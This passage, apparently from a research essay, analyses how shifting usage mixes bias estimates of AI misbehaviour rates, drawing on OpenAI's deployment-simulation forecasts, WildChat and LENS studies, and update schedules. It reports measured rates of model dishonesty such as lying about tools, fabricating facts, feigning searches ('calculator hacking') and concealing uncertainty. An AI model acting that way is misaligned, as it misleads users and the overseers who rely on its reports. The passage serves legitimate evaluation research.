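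Researchers who monitor other kinds of machine learning have reached much the same view. *Failing Loudly* (2018), an early comparison of methods for detecting shifts, noted that data shift constantly and often harmlessly, and recommended checking accuracy on labelled examples from the new data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitoring system should raise an alarm only when errors have increased by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

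A large shift can even make a model look better. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, counted a shift as harmful only if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points, the largest drop expected from chance with 1,280 test cases. In the Adult Income dataset, the inputs shifted so much that a detector without access to the correct answers would have flagged the change, but the model's accuracy rose.

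For language models, the best evidence comes from Seegmiller and Preum's *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026). They fine-tuned small models on WildChat prompts from one period or group of users, then tested them on prompts from another. A stronger model judged whether these models or an "oracle" model, fine-tuned on prompts from the target period or group, gave better answers. The researchers also measured how similar the two sets of prompts were with MAUVE, a score near 1 for similar texts and near 0 for very different ones.

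| Shift | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between periods | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Between user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |

The prompts differed more between periods than between user groups, but the models did far worse when the user group changed. Part of this may come from the experiment's design, because the oracle for a later period could also train on earlier months, so the two models in that comparison had partly similar training data. The test also measures how well training carries over to new prompts, not the error in a weighted score.

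Distance was still informative within one kind of shift. As the gap between the training and test periods grew, the prompts became less similar and the models lost more often. An evaluator could reasonably use distance as an easily computed sign that the mix has changed, then calculate the staleness error to find out whether the change matters.

### Reweighting old test results

If only the shares have changed, the evaluator does not have to repeat any tests. The evaluator can multiply the old estimate of each r_k by its new weight and add up the results. This is the same as counting each old item in category k w_k,new / w_k,old times. When agentic use goes from 5% to 20%, each old agentic turn counts 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 times, and each old chat turn counts 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84 times. The score goes from 29.5 to 88.

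*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for reweighting old language model test results to match new traffic. The rate within each category must be the same in the old and new traffic, and the old sample must include every category that appears in the new mix. The method also assumes that the ratios of new to old weights are known. The paper derives this part of the method in theory, and its experiments test a different part.

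The new weights are also estimates, but this matters little for large categories. With 100,000 sampled turns, an agentic share of 20% is accurate to about a quarter of a percentage point, which adds an uncertainty of about 0.0025 × 390 ≈ 1 per 100,000 to the score of 88.

The more serious problem is that a few old items may have to represent a large part of current use. Evaluators can measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, compares the problem to an opinion poll, in which each person's answer should carry about the same weight. If a few people's answers are counted many times, the result depends mostly on those people, however many others took part.

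If item i counts u_i times, the usual formula for the effective sample size is (Σ u_i)² / Σ u_i², which *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) credits to the statistician Leslie Kish. With n old items, category k has about n w_k,old of them, and each counts w_k,new / w_k,old times. Then Σ u_i = n and Σ u_i² = n Σ w_k,new² / w_k,old, which gives

effective sample size = n / Σ (w_k,new² / w_k,old)

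The table applies this to 1,000 old test items.

| Change in agentic share | Old agentic items | Σ w_new² / w_old | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 50 | 1.05 | 950 |
| 5% to 20% | 50 | 1.47 | 679 |
| 0.5% to 20% | 5 | 8.64 | 116 |
| 0% to 20% | 0 | infinite | 0 |

Doubling the agentic share does almost no harm. In the third row, however, five agentic items determine a fifth of the score, and each counts 40 times.

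The formula can be misleading for rare behaviours. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) points out that it uses only the weights and ignores what the evaluator wants to estimate, so the same reweighted sample can work well for one quantity and be "disastrous" for another.

For a rare behaviour, the variance of the reweighted score is approximately Σ (w_k,new² / w_k,old) r_k / n, while a fresh random sample of the same size would have a variance of about Σ w_k,new r_k / n. In the running example, with rates of 10 in chat and 400 in agentic use, a million old turns give as precise an estimate as about 269,000 new ones, not the 679,000 that the formula gives, because nearly all the occurrences are in agentic use, where the old sample has the fewest turns. If the two rates were swapped, a million old turns would give as precise an estimate as about 1.16 million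 new ones, because the old sample contains more chat than a new one would.

Adding a small number of new test items in the category that has grown can restore most of the lost precision. If the evaluator adds 150 recent agentic items to the original 1,000, the sample has 950 chat items and 200 agentic ones, close to the new mix. The effective sample size rises from 679 to about 1,145, so each new item increases it by about three times as much as it would in a sample that already matched current use.

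Reweighting cannot account for a category missing from the old sample, because there is no result to multiply by the new weight. Suppose always-on agents now make up 2% of turns, and their rate could be anywhere from 10 to 2,000 per 100,000. They would contribute between 0.2 and 40 per 100,000 to the weighted rate, and the upper figure is more than the original score of 29.5. The evaluator could report that range, but only new tests would narrow it. Williams and colleagues similarly note that replaying old conversation prefixes may not reveal risks that come from a model's new abilities.

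### When the requests within a category change

Reweighting also goes wrong if the rates no longer hold. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, divide a change in a model's average error into a part that comes from different inputs and a part that comes from different results on the same inputs. With usage categories in place of their inputs, the change in the weighted rate R is

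R_new − R_old = Σ (w_k,new − w_k,old) r_k,old + Σ w_k,new (r_k,new − r_k,old)

Reweighting removes the first sum, which is the staleness error, but does not change the second, which is the effect of changed rates. If the model is the same in both periods, the second sum measures within-category drift.

Suppose that agentic use rises from 5% to 20% of turns and people also start giving agents longer tasks, so that the agentic rate rises from 400 to 600 per 100,000. The true weighted rate is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 600 = 128 per 100,000. Reweighting the old results gives 88, which is 40 too low. If agentic use had stayed at 5%, the same rise in its rate would have added only 10. Checking that a category's old rate still holds therefore becomes more important as the category grows.

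Evaluators can look for early signs of change without running a model, for example by comparing the length of requests or the number of tool calls in each category. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts from different periods and found that the later ones tended to be longer, more structured and less casual, with explicit instructions about format. The sample is small, and longer prompts do not necessarily cause more misbehaviour, but a change like this would be a good reason to test misbehaviour rates directly.

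For a direct test, the evaluator draws one random sample of recent requests in a category and another of requests in the same category from the old period. The evaluator then runs the same model on both samples, with the same tools, standing instructions and grader, and compares the two rates.

An evaluator would need about 19,500 agentic turns from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 400 to 600 per 100,000 with an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. Detecting a rise of the same proportion in chat, from 10 to 15 per 100,000, would take about 785,000 turns from each period. The chat rise would also add only 4 per 100,000 to the weighted rate, compared with 40 for the agentic rise. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore test the agentic category first.

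Before looking at the results, the evaluator should decide how large a change would matter. Singh and colleagues require users of their method to choose both a minimum increase in error and a minimum size for the affected group, because people start to ignore alarms when many are trivial. The method then tests whether any group above that size has had its error rise by more than the chosen amount. An average can hide such a group. In their example, a model that predicts hospital readmissions is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another, but this small overall difference could include a harmful drop for some patients. Similarly, an agentic rate could stay stable while performance improves on short tasks and worsens on long ones.

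Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed and an evaluator runs an independent test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. Testing ten categories each week would raise that chance further.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way to check repeatedly without accumulating false alarms. The evaluator first calculates an upper confidence limit for the old rate. After each new batch of graded results, the evaluator calculates a lower confidence limit for the new rate, using a method that stays valid no matter how many checks are made. The evaluator raises an alarm only if the new lower limit exceeds the old upper limit plus the tolerance. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level fixed at the start, such as 5%. The method still requires graded results from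 current traffic, so it cannot replace the fresh samples.

If a test shows within-category drift, the simplest remedy is to replace the old rate with the new one, but splitting the category may be better if the evaluator can tell what changed. For example, the agentic rate of 400 could be the average of short tasks, which have a rate of 300 and make up 90% of agentic turns, and long tasks, which have a rate of 1,300 and make up 10%. If long tasks grow to 30% of agentic turns, the average becomes 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 1,300 = 600, even though neither rate has changed. If short and long tasks were separate categories, reweighting the old results would give the correct 128.

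Splitting categories leaves fewer old items in each one. Here, the effective sample size of the 1,000 old items falls from 679 to about 547, and only five of the 1,000 are long tasks. Five is far too few to estimate a rate of 1,300 per 100,000, so the evaluator would need new tests of long tasks anyway.

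## Tests of how well older traffic predicts current behaviour

An evaluator can calculate the staleness error exactly only after measuring the new usage mix. Researchers can learn how large such errors tend to be by using older conversations to forecast a model's behaviour, then comparing the forecast with its behaviour in real use. OpenAI has done this for three model releases, in research that Williams and colleagues published in June 2026.

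### Forecasts for three releases

OpenAI calls its replay method deployment simulation. For each release, the researchers had the new model continue prefixes from the previous model's ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or violence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. After the release, the researchers applied the same grading to the new model's real traffic.

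Grading both sets in the same way makes the comparison fair, but the test then measures only how well the method predicts the grader's verdicts. If the grader missed half of all invented facts, both the forecast and the measured rate would be half the true rate, and the forecast would still look accurate.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations.

| Model | Dates of the traffic | Conversations |
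|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

If the researchers sampled evenly within each period, the prefixes were on average about six to ten weeks older than the traffic they were meant to predict. The study therefore tests weights a couple of months old and provides little evidence about weights a year old.

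The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in early March, improved the replay system after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They could not have tuned the April forecasts to fit the results, but they did not make them entirely before the release.

OpenAI puts the median error at 1.5×. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some of these behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecast can get a high correlation just by telling the common ones from the rare ones.

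The results for GPT-5.4 varied widely between behaviours. All figures in this selection are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
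| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

### A simple forecast that was hard to beat

The researchers also tried assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had, which takes much less work than simulation. They scored each forecast by how likely the real counts would be if it were right. Simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Its average score over all 20 was slightly worse, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

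Three behaviours largely decided that average. Simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking and much better on lying about tools. The differences on the other 17 roughly cancelled out. The registered comparison used the wrong rate for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simple forecast look worse than it was. That comparison was more favourable to simulation, putting it ahead on 12 behaviours.

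The simple forecast did well partly because there was often little change to predict. Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than 1.5× between the two models, and simulation was more accurate on only three of those. Among the 11 that changed more, it was more accurate on eight. These results suggest that reusing a two-month-old chat score would often have been about right. They don't prove that the usage mix was stable, since a better-behaved model and riskier requests could have offset each other.

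Simulation is more useful for spotting changes, which the simple forecast by definition never predicts. Across the three releases, simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 84% of the rates that changed by at least 1.5×. For disallowed content alone, it did so in 12 of 13 such cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's deliberately difficult test prompts. But a developer learns which rates have changed only after the release, so it cannot choose the better method for each behaviour in advance.

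### Separating old traffic from an unrealistic replay

A forecast can be wrong because the conversations are old or because the replay differs from the real product. For example, tools might return different results during the replay, or the replay might run the model through different software. Williams and colleagues separate these two sources of error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4.

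Let F be the forecast from GPT-5.2's prefixes, S the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own prefixes, and A the real rate. Then

F / A = (F / S) × (S / A)

F / S isolates the effect of using older prefixes, which the paper calls prefix error. S and A come from the same model and the same period's traffic, so S / A measures the mismatch between the replay and the real product. These two errors can cancel. If old prefixes halved the estimate and the replay doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right, and anyone checking only the final error would miss both.

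Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5×. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. If old prefixes account for at most a factor of 2.5, the replay accounts for at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was sampling replies through a different system from the one that serves real users, a mismatch OpenAI has since fixed.

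An error of 2.5× can still matter. In the running example, the weighted rate would rise 2.5-fold if agentic use grew from 5% to about 16% of turns.

Prefix error also covers more than staleness error. It includes drift within categories, and it includes an effect unrelated to users, because prefixes contain the earlier model's replies. GPT-5.4 was continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun, and might have steered them differently. Chance also adds to the error for rare behaviours. In 200,000 replies, a behaviour with a rate of 2 per 100,000 should occur about four times, but two or six would not be surprising.

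However, the test included some seasonal change. The GPT-5.2 traffic covered the Christmas holidays, when many students are away from school, and the GPT-5.4 traffic came from two weeks in March.

The split covers only one release, and prefix error may have been larger for some behaviours in an earlier one. Before the GPT-5.2 release, simulation would have put that model's rate of disallowed sexual content at 37.8 per 100,000, down from a simulated 56.2 for GPT-5.1. The actual rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.2 again for the comparison with GPT-5.4, they got 100.3, which is much closer to the actual rate.

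The later simulation presumably used GPT-5.2's own traffic. If the replay was otherwise the same, the change in conversations moved the estimate by about 2.7× and explains why the original forecast went in the wrong direction. The researchers may also have changed the replay between the two runs, so 2.7× is only a rough indication, but it is still a good reason not to treat 2.5× as an upper limit for adjacent periods.

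A developer can remove part of the replay error by using the simulation only for the ratio between an older and a newer model's rates. Simulation put harassment at 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, well below the real rates of 56.0 and 63.4. The developer already knows GPT-5.2's real rate, so it could multiply that rate by the simulated ratio and forecast 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 ≈ 54 for GPT-5.4. That forecast is too low by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 for the simulated rate.

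This correction lowers the median error from about 1.5× to 1.25× across the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures for both models. But it makes four of the nine forecasts worse, so the evidence that it helps is modest. It would not help with a behaviour that the replay distorts differently for each model.

### Recent weeks or a longer window

Williams and colleagues sampled from long windows because these cover more kinds of conversation and are less affected by the season. They later thought the most recent traffic might have been better. The GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January, so the forecast left out more than a month of traffic just before GPT-5.4 came out.

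They changed their minds after comparing how much each behaviour's rate varied within one model's deployment with how much it changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. However, the behaviours that varied most did so mainly between models.

If changing requests caused the variation within a deployment, a sample from its last weeks should resemble the next deployment more closely than a sample from the whole period. But some of the variation may have come from OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions. Choosing newer prefixes would not correct for those updates, because the replay gives old and new prefixes the same instructions.

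Chance probably also explains some of the variation. If the weekly rates come from the same samples as the forecasts, GPT-5's 200,000 conversations were spread over about 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. A behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear 1.4 times in an average week's sample and not at all in about one week in four. The researchers dropped weeks with unusually small samples, but that wouldn't remove this noise.

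The case for recent data is therefore plausible but weakly supported. A better test would forecast the same release twice, once from the last two weeks of traffic and once from the last three months, using equal numbers of prefixes and the same replay system. Comparing both forecasts with the real rates would show which window was better for that release, and repeating the test over a few releases would show whether the result was consistent.

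A large developer would lose little precision by using a short window. ChatGPT handles billions of messages a day, so OpenAI could draw 200,000 conversations from a single week as easily as from three months. However, an unusual week would distort a one-week sample more than a three-month one. An outside researcher with a small dataset faces a harder choice, because discarding older conversations also makes every estimate less precise.

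### Conversations from 2023 and 2024

Williams and colleagues tested much older traffic by taking 100,000 WildChat conversations, roughly two to three years old, and having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply. The mean error against real ChatGPT rates was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× with recent traffic. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

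*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis by two members of the team, added GPT-5 and the older model o3 and used a slightly different list of behaviours. Its error figures are higher and should not be mixed with the main paper's.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 5 |
| Behaviours | 20 | 19 |
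| WildChat compared with recent traffic | mean error of 2.44× against 1.75× | errors 1.86 times as large |
| Mean WildChat error for misalignment, grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| The same, grader does not see the reasoning | 3.1× | 4.0× |

The last row matters to outside evaluators, who usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. In both analyses, estimates made without that reasoning were only somewhat worse on average. For concealed uncertainty, though, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled, probably because a grader who can't see the reasoning can't easily tell that the model hid its doubts.

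The age of the WildChat traffic, two or three years, may not explain all of the gap between 2.44× and 1.75×, because WildChat also differs from ChatGPT traffic in its users and their conversations. Its users were people who agreed to publish their chats in return for free access. About two thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The earlier replies in the conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even a WildChat collected last month would presumably differ from ChatGPT traffic from the same month.

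OpenAI could separate the effects of age and sampling if it still had ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that it was allowed to use. Comparing forecasts from old and new ChatGPT traffic would show the effect of age, and comparing WildChat with ChatGPT traffic from the same months would show the effect of who was sampled. Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to age.

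The gap also understates how much the conversations differ. Both sets of forecasts are subject to replay error, which can hide a difference between the two sources or exaggerate it for particular behaviours.

### Errors of 37× in agentic categories

Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours they consider most relevant to agentic tasks as for the others. The six are misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty.

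The real rates behind that number came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex, so this was not a test on agentic traffic. Several of the behaviours, such as fabricating facts, are also common in ordinary chat.

The size of the gap is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the analysis. Six of the eight misalignment behaviours are in the agentic group, yet the mean error for all eight was only 3.6×. If the agentic errors had a simple average of 37× or more, the mean for all eight would be at least 28×. Sheahan and Carroll must have calculated the two averages differently.

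A few extreme misses probably account for most of the 37×. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of all their WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so most of the agentic predictions must have been too. A handful of predictions that miss by a factor of a hundred or more can still make a simple average very large, and such misses can easily happen when a behaviour occurs once or never in the sample.

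The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Predictions for these six behaviours were also significantly worse on a separate statistical measure that accounts for small counts. There is good reason to expect this, because WildChat's short conversations give a model few chances to misreport what a tool did. A public chat dataset might therefore give evaluators a fair estimate of harassment but a badly wrong estimate of lying about tools.

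Older conversations may be better for ranking models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models.

However, Petri scores do not measure real use, and both methods might be measuring general model quality. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models on each behaviour and compared the order with real traffic, the average rank correlation was 0.57, which is well above chance but far from reliable. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured OpenAI's models in the 15-model ranking. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

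### What LENS found about older prompts

Seegmiller and Preum took both their old and new prompts from WildChat, so they compare data from the same product. Their LENS experiments, published in April 2026, cover 192 combinations of training and test data. Of these, 64 compare different periods, 56 compare user groups and 72 compare places such as California and Paris. They fine-tuned three small base models on each of 27 sets of prompts, producing 81 models. They kept only the first prompt of each conversation, and only if it was in English.

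The comparisons over time use prompts sorted by date and divided into 12 groups of equal size. These groups are called "months", but a group would cover less time in a busy period than in a quiet one.

They used MAUVE, a similarity score that other researchers had developed for judging machine-written text, to measure how much the prompts had changed. A language model first turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method then groups these lists into clusters and calculates what share of each of the two sets of prompts falls into each cluster. It mixes the two sets in varying proportions, measures how much each set differs from each mixture, and combines the results into one score, which is 1 if the shares are identical.

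| Comparison | Average MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Random splits of the same prompts | 0.96 |
| Different user groups | 0.61 |
| Different periods | 0.54 |
| Different places | 0.05 |

Random splits score slightly below 1 because each sample has only 1,000 prompts, so the shares differ a little by chance. The drop from 0.96 to 0.54 is good evidence that people's prompts changed within about 13 months. A MAUVE score of 0.54 does not mean that 54% of the prompts stayed the same.

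The clusters are much like usage categories, and their shares are like usage weights, except that a program sets the cluster boundaries. Like total variation distance, MAUVE therefore doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves in each cluster.

In LENS, models lost 73% of comparisons overall against an "oracle" model trained on data like the test prompts. Most of that comes from differences between user groups and places, where the loss rates were 87% and 88%. In the comparison over time, the model trained on older data lost 44% and won 37%. Excluding ties, it lost about 54%, which is close to even. The 73% figure therefore greatly overstates the effect of data going out of date.

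Even so, the comparison over time may understate how much is lost by relying on older traffic, because the oracle also trained on earlier months. For the last of the 12 months, only about a twelfth of its training prompts would have come from the test month. In the other comparisons, all the oracle's training prompts came from the group or place being tested, which gave it a much bigger advantage. A second oracle trained only on the test month would have made the results easier to compare.

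LENS varies the training data rather than the test data, so it provides only indirect evidence about evaluation weights. For example, if people start asking for answers in a strict new format, a small model trained on older prompts might often get the format wrong and lose to the oracle. But if the new format doesn't affect how often a finished model invents facts, a test based on the older prompts would still measure that rate correctly.

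The opposite could also happen. A judge might rate both models in a comparison equally on new requests about medicines, so the comparison would show no disadvantage from older training data. But if those requests led to more invented facts than the old ones did, an evaluator using old prompts would still underestimate how often the models invent facts.

The LENS judge, GPT-4o, also chose the better of two answers and did not count misbehaviour, so a model can lose every comparison by being slightly less helpful without breaking any rule. A direct test of evaluation weights would need one model to answer both the old and the new prompts, and a grader that recorded how often each behaviour occurred. Williams and colleagues do this for GPT-5.4, so their results are more informative for evaluators even though they cover a much shorter time span.

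### Agents and new abilities

The evidence is fairly encouraging for ordinary chat, where traffic from the previous model usually predicted misbehaviour to within a factor of about two. Part of that error came from a replay system that OpenAI can improve. However, the forecasts covered only thinking models in the GPT-5 series, used through ChatGPT, and the samples excluded conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues say their results should not be taken as evidence that the method would still work after a step change in what models can do for users.

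OpenAI has tested part of the method on agentic work, using about 120,000 Codex tasks from its own staff. A second language model imitated the tools' responses so that the model under test could not damage real systems. This second model had access to the original code, the original run and records of past tool responses. With these aids, a judge picked the replay as the real run 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without them. A judge who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the replay half the time.

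When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex traffic, its misbehaviour rates were close to those in real use. This suggests that a replay can be realistic even with many tool calls. But the model and the prefixes came from the same period, so the test didn't measure how quickly agentic prefixes go out of date. The 2.5× found in chat may not apply to coding agents, where the mix of work has changed faster.

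OpenAI has used the method for later launches. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the estimates as a snapshot of one point in time, since both the traffic and OpenAI's own processing and grading systems drift. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared two models on the same older coding tasks, which doesn't test a forecast against rates after release. The replays were also less convincing than before, as the judge picked them as real 42.6% of the time.

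A step change is harder to predict than ordinary drift because old prefixes can't contain requests that nobody had reason to make. Sampling from people who already have the new model partly solves this. For GPT-5.5's coding forecast, OpenAI mixed GPT-5.4 traffic with staff conversations with a nearly finished version of GPT-5.5. The staff conversations could include requests that people made only because the new model could handle them, but OpenAI's staff may not develop the same new habits as its customers.

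OpenAI could use traffic from around the launch of ChatGPT Work in July 2026 to measure the effect of a past step change. One model, with the same tools and instructions, would continue conversations from the weeks before the launch and from the weeks after every plan had access. The difference in misbehaviour rates would be the error in a forecast based on the older traffic, and splitting it by category would show whether agentic requests caused most of the error.

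## How often to re-estimate the weights

Evaluators should re-estimate usage weights before the staleness error exceeds what they are willing to accept. With the same traffic, the error can reach that limit in a month for one behaviour and in years for another.

### Steady drift

Let g_k be the change in category k's share each month. If the shares keep moving at this pace and the rates stay the same, the staleness error after T months is T times Σ g_k r_k. With E as the largest error the evaluator will tolerate, the longest safe interval is

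T = E / |Σ g_k r_k|

In the running example, suppose agentic use gains 1.5 percentage points a month and chat loses the same amount. The error then grows by 0.015 × 400 − 0.015 × 10 = 5.85 per 100,000 turns each month. If the evaluator tolerates an error of 20% of the original score of 29.5, which is 5.9, the weights last about one month.

For invented facts, with rates of 900 per 100,000 in chat and 1,000 in agentic use, the same drift raises the score by only 1.5 a month. Even if every turn became agentic, the score would rise only from 905 to 1,000, so it would never exceed a 20% tolerance. With a 2% tolerance, or 18.1 per 100,000, the weights would still last a year.

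The same calculation gives rough intervals for real products. ChatGPT's topic shares moved by 21.6 points in 26 months, or about 0.83 points a month. If a behaviour's rate ranges from 10 to 60 per 100,000 across topics and its overall score is 30, the error in that score grows by at most 0.42 a month on average. At that pace, the error would take at least 14 months to reach 20% of the score.

In Claude Code, the share of sessions spent operating software grew from 14% to 21% in six months. If unauthorised actions were ten times as common in those sessions as in others, their overall rate would exceed a 20% tolerance after about four months.

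A single count of the traffic provides weights for every behaviour, so the behaviour with the shortest interval sets the schedule.

### Irregular drift

Usage rarely moves so evenly. A random walk is a simple model of irregular movement, in which the share rises or falls by a random amount each week, regardless of earlier moves. Because some of the moves cancel, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time. If the share of agentic use typically moves 0.5 points a week, it will typically be 1 point from its starting point after four weeks and 3.6 points after a year.

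The tolerance of 5.9 per 100,000 corresponds to 1.5 points of agentic share. The share typically moves that much in nine weeks, but there is about a one-in-three chance that it will have moved further by then. To be 95% sure of staying within the tolerance, an evaluator would have to recount after a little over two weeks.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, used this model to estimate how long an evaluation of a deployed agent stays useful. The agent, Zara, conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. Zhang and Esposito corrected for how strict each reviewer was, then estimated how much Zara's reliability changed for reasons other than the three software releases micro1 recorded.

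After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty was as large as the biggest change seen around any release. The five-week estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1 to 21 weeks) because 14 batches are too few to measure the rate of movement well.

The study measured reliability rather than usage weights, but changes in usage may have caused part of the movement. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Much of the movement came in a few steps. Once the researchers allowed for jumps of any size in the score at the releases and in late May, they could not detect any further movement. A random walk is therefore a reasonable way to choose a schedule, but it would describe any particular month poorly.

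### Old data or noisy data

An evaluator with a small weekly sample must also decide how far back to go. Adding older weeks reduces the noise, but they describe a mix that has since moved. If the share follows a random walk, the best compromise is to move the previous estimate part of the way toward the newest sample:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (newest sample − old estimate)

K is the weight on the newest sample. It depends on q, which is the variance of the true weekly movement divided by the variance of the sampling noise in one week's estimate. After enough weeks, K settles at

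K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

The formula comes from tracking the variance of the estimate's error, with all variances in units of the sampling variance. If the error variance is P just after an update, it is P + q a week later. The best weighted average of the old estimate and the new sample gives the new sample a weight of K = (P + q) / (P + q + 1), and the error variance of the result is also K. In the long run that variance must equal P again, so K = P and K = (K + q) / (K + q + 1). This simplifies to K² + qK − q = 0, and the formula is its positive solution. Zhang and Esposito give an equivalent expression for the uncertainty left after each batch.

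The table applies the formula to a 5% share that typically moves 0.5 points a week. The errors are standard deviations, in percentage points.

| Items labelled each week | K | Error using the latest week alone | Error using K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.069 | 0.068 |

With 1,000 items a week, the latest week gets 51% of the weight, the week before it 25% and the week before that 12%. With 100,000 items a week, older weeks add almost nothing. A large developer can therefore rely on the latest full week, as long as it allows for calendar cycles.

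An outsider with 100 items a week has to pool several weeks, which reduces the error in the weighted rate from about 8.5 to 3.8 per 100,000. But the pooled estimate lags if the share is steadily rising or falling. If agentic use is growing by 1.5 points a month, an estimate with K = 0.20 will be about 1.3 points too low on average, which uses up most of the 20% tolerance.

To find q, an evaluator has to subtract twice the sampling variance from the variance of the measured week-to-week changes, which leaves the variance of the true movement. The sampling variance is doubled because each change involves two noisy samples. In the middle row of the table, the measured share would typically change by about 1.1 points from one week to the next, more than double the true movement of 0.5. An evaluator who skipped the subtraction would set K too high and react to noise.

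Outsiders can also combine a small sample of their own with published figures. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lets anyone reuse and adapt OpenAI's usage data. Suppose a published share is precise but 13 weeks old, and the true share typically moves 0.5 points a week. The best combined estimate would give a fresh sample of 1,000 items about 87% of the weight, but a fresh sample of 100 only about 41%. This works only if both sources describe the same product and users, so consumer chat figures would add little for someone testing a coding agent.

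The best updating rule also depends on the shape of the drift. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) compared three weighting rules for combining the outputs of several prediction models. One kept the original weights, one recalculated them from a recent window of data, and one gradually gave older data less weight. The table gives the share of true cases that the combined models missed.

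| Drift | Original weights | Recent window | Gradual fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 15.2% | 11.9% | 12.7% |
| Gradual | 5.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Recurring | 16.0% | 12.7% | 13.6% |

Updating helped when the change was sudden or recurring and made almost no difference when it was gradual. These weights are on models rather than on kinds of use, so the numbers do not apply here. But the pattern is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which old weights are harmless as long as the drift stays small.

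### Schedules and triggers

Evaluators can update the weights on fixed dates or when they see signs that usage has changed. A fixed schedule is simple and accounts for changes nobody expected, but a product launch the day after an update can leave the weights wrong for months. Waiting for signs of change can allow an update within days, but only for events that someone thought to watch for.

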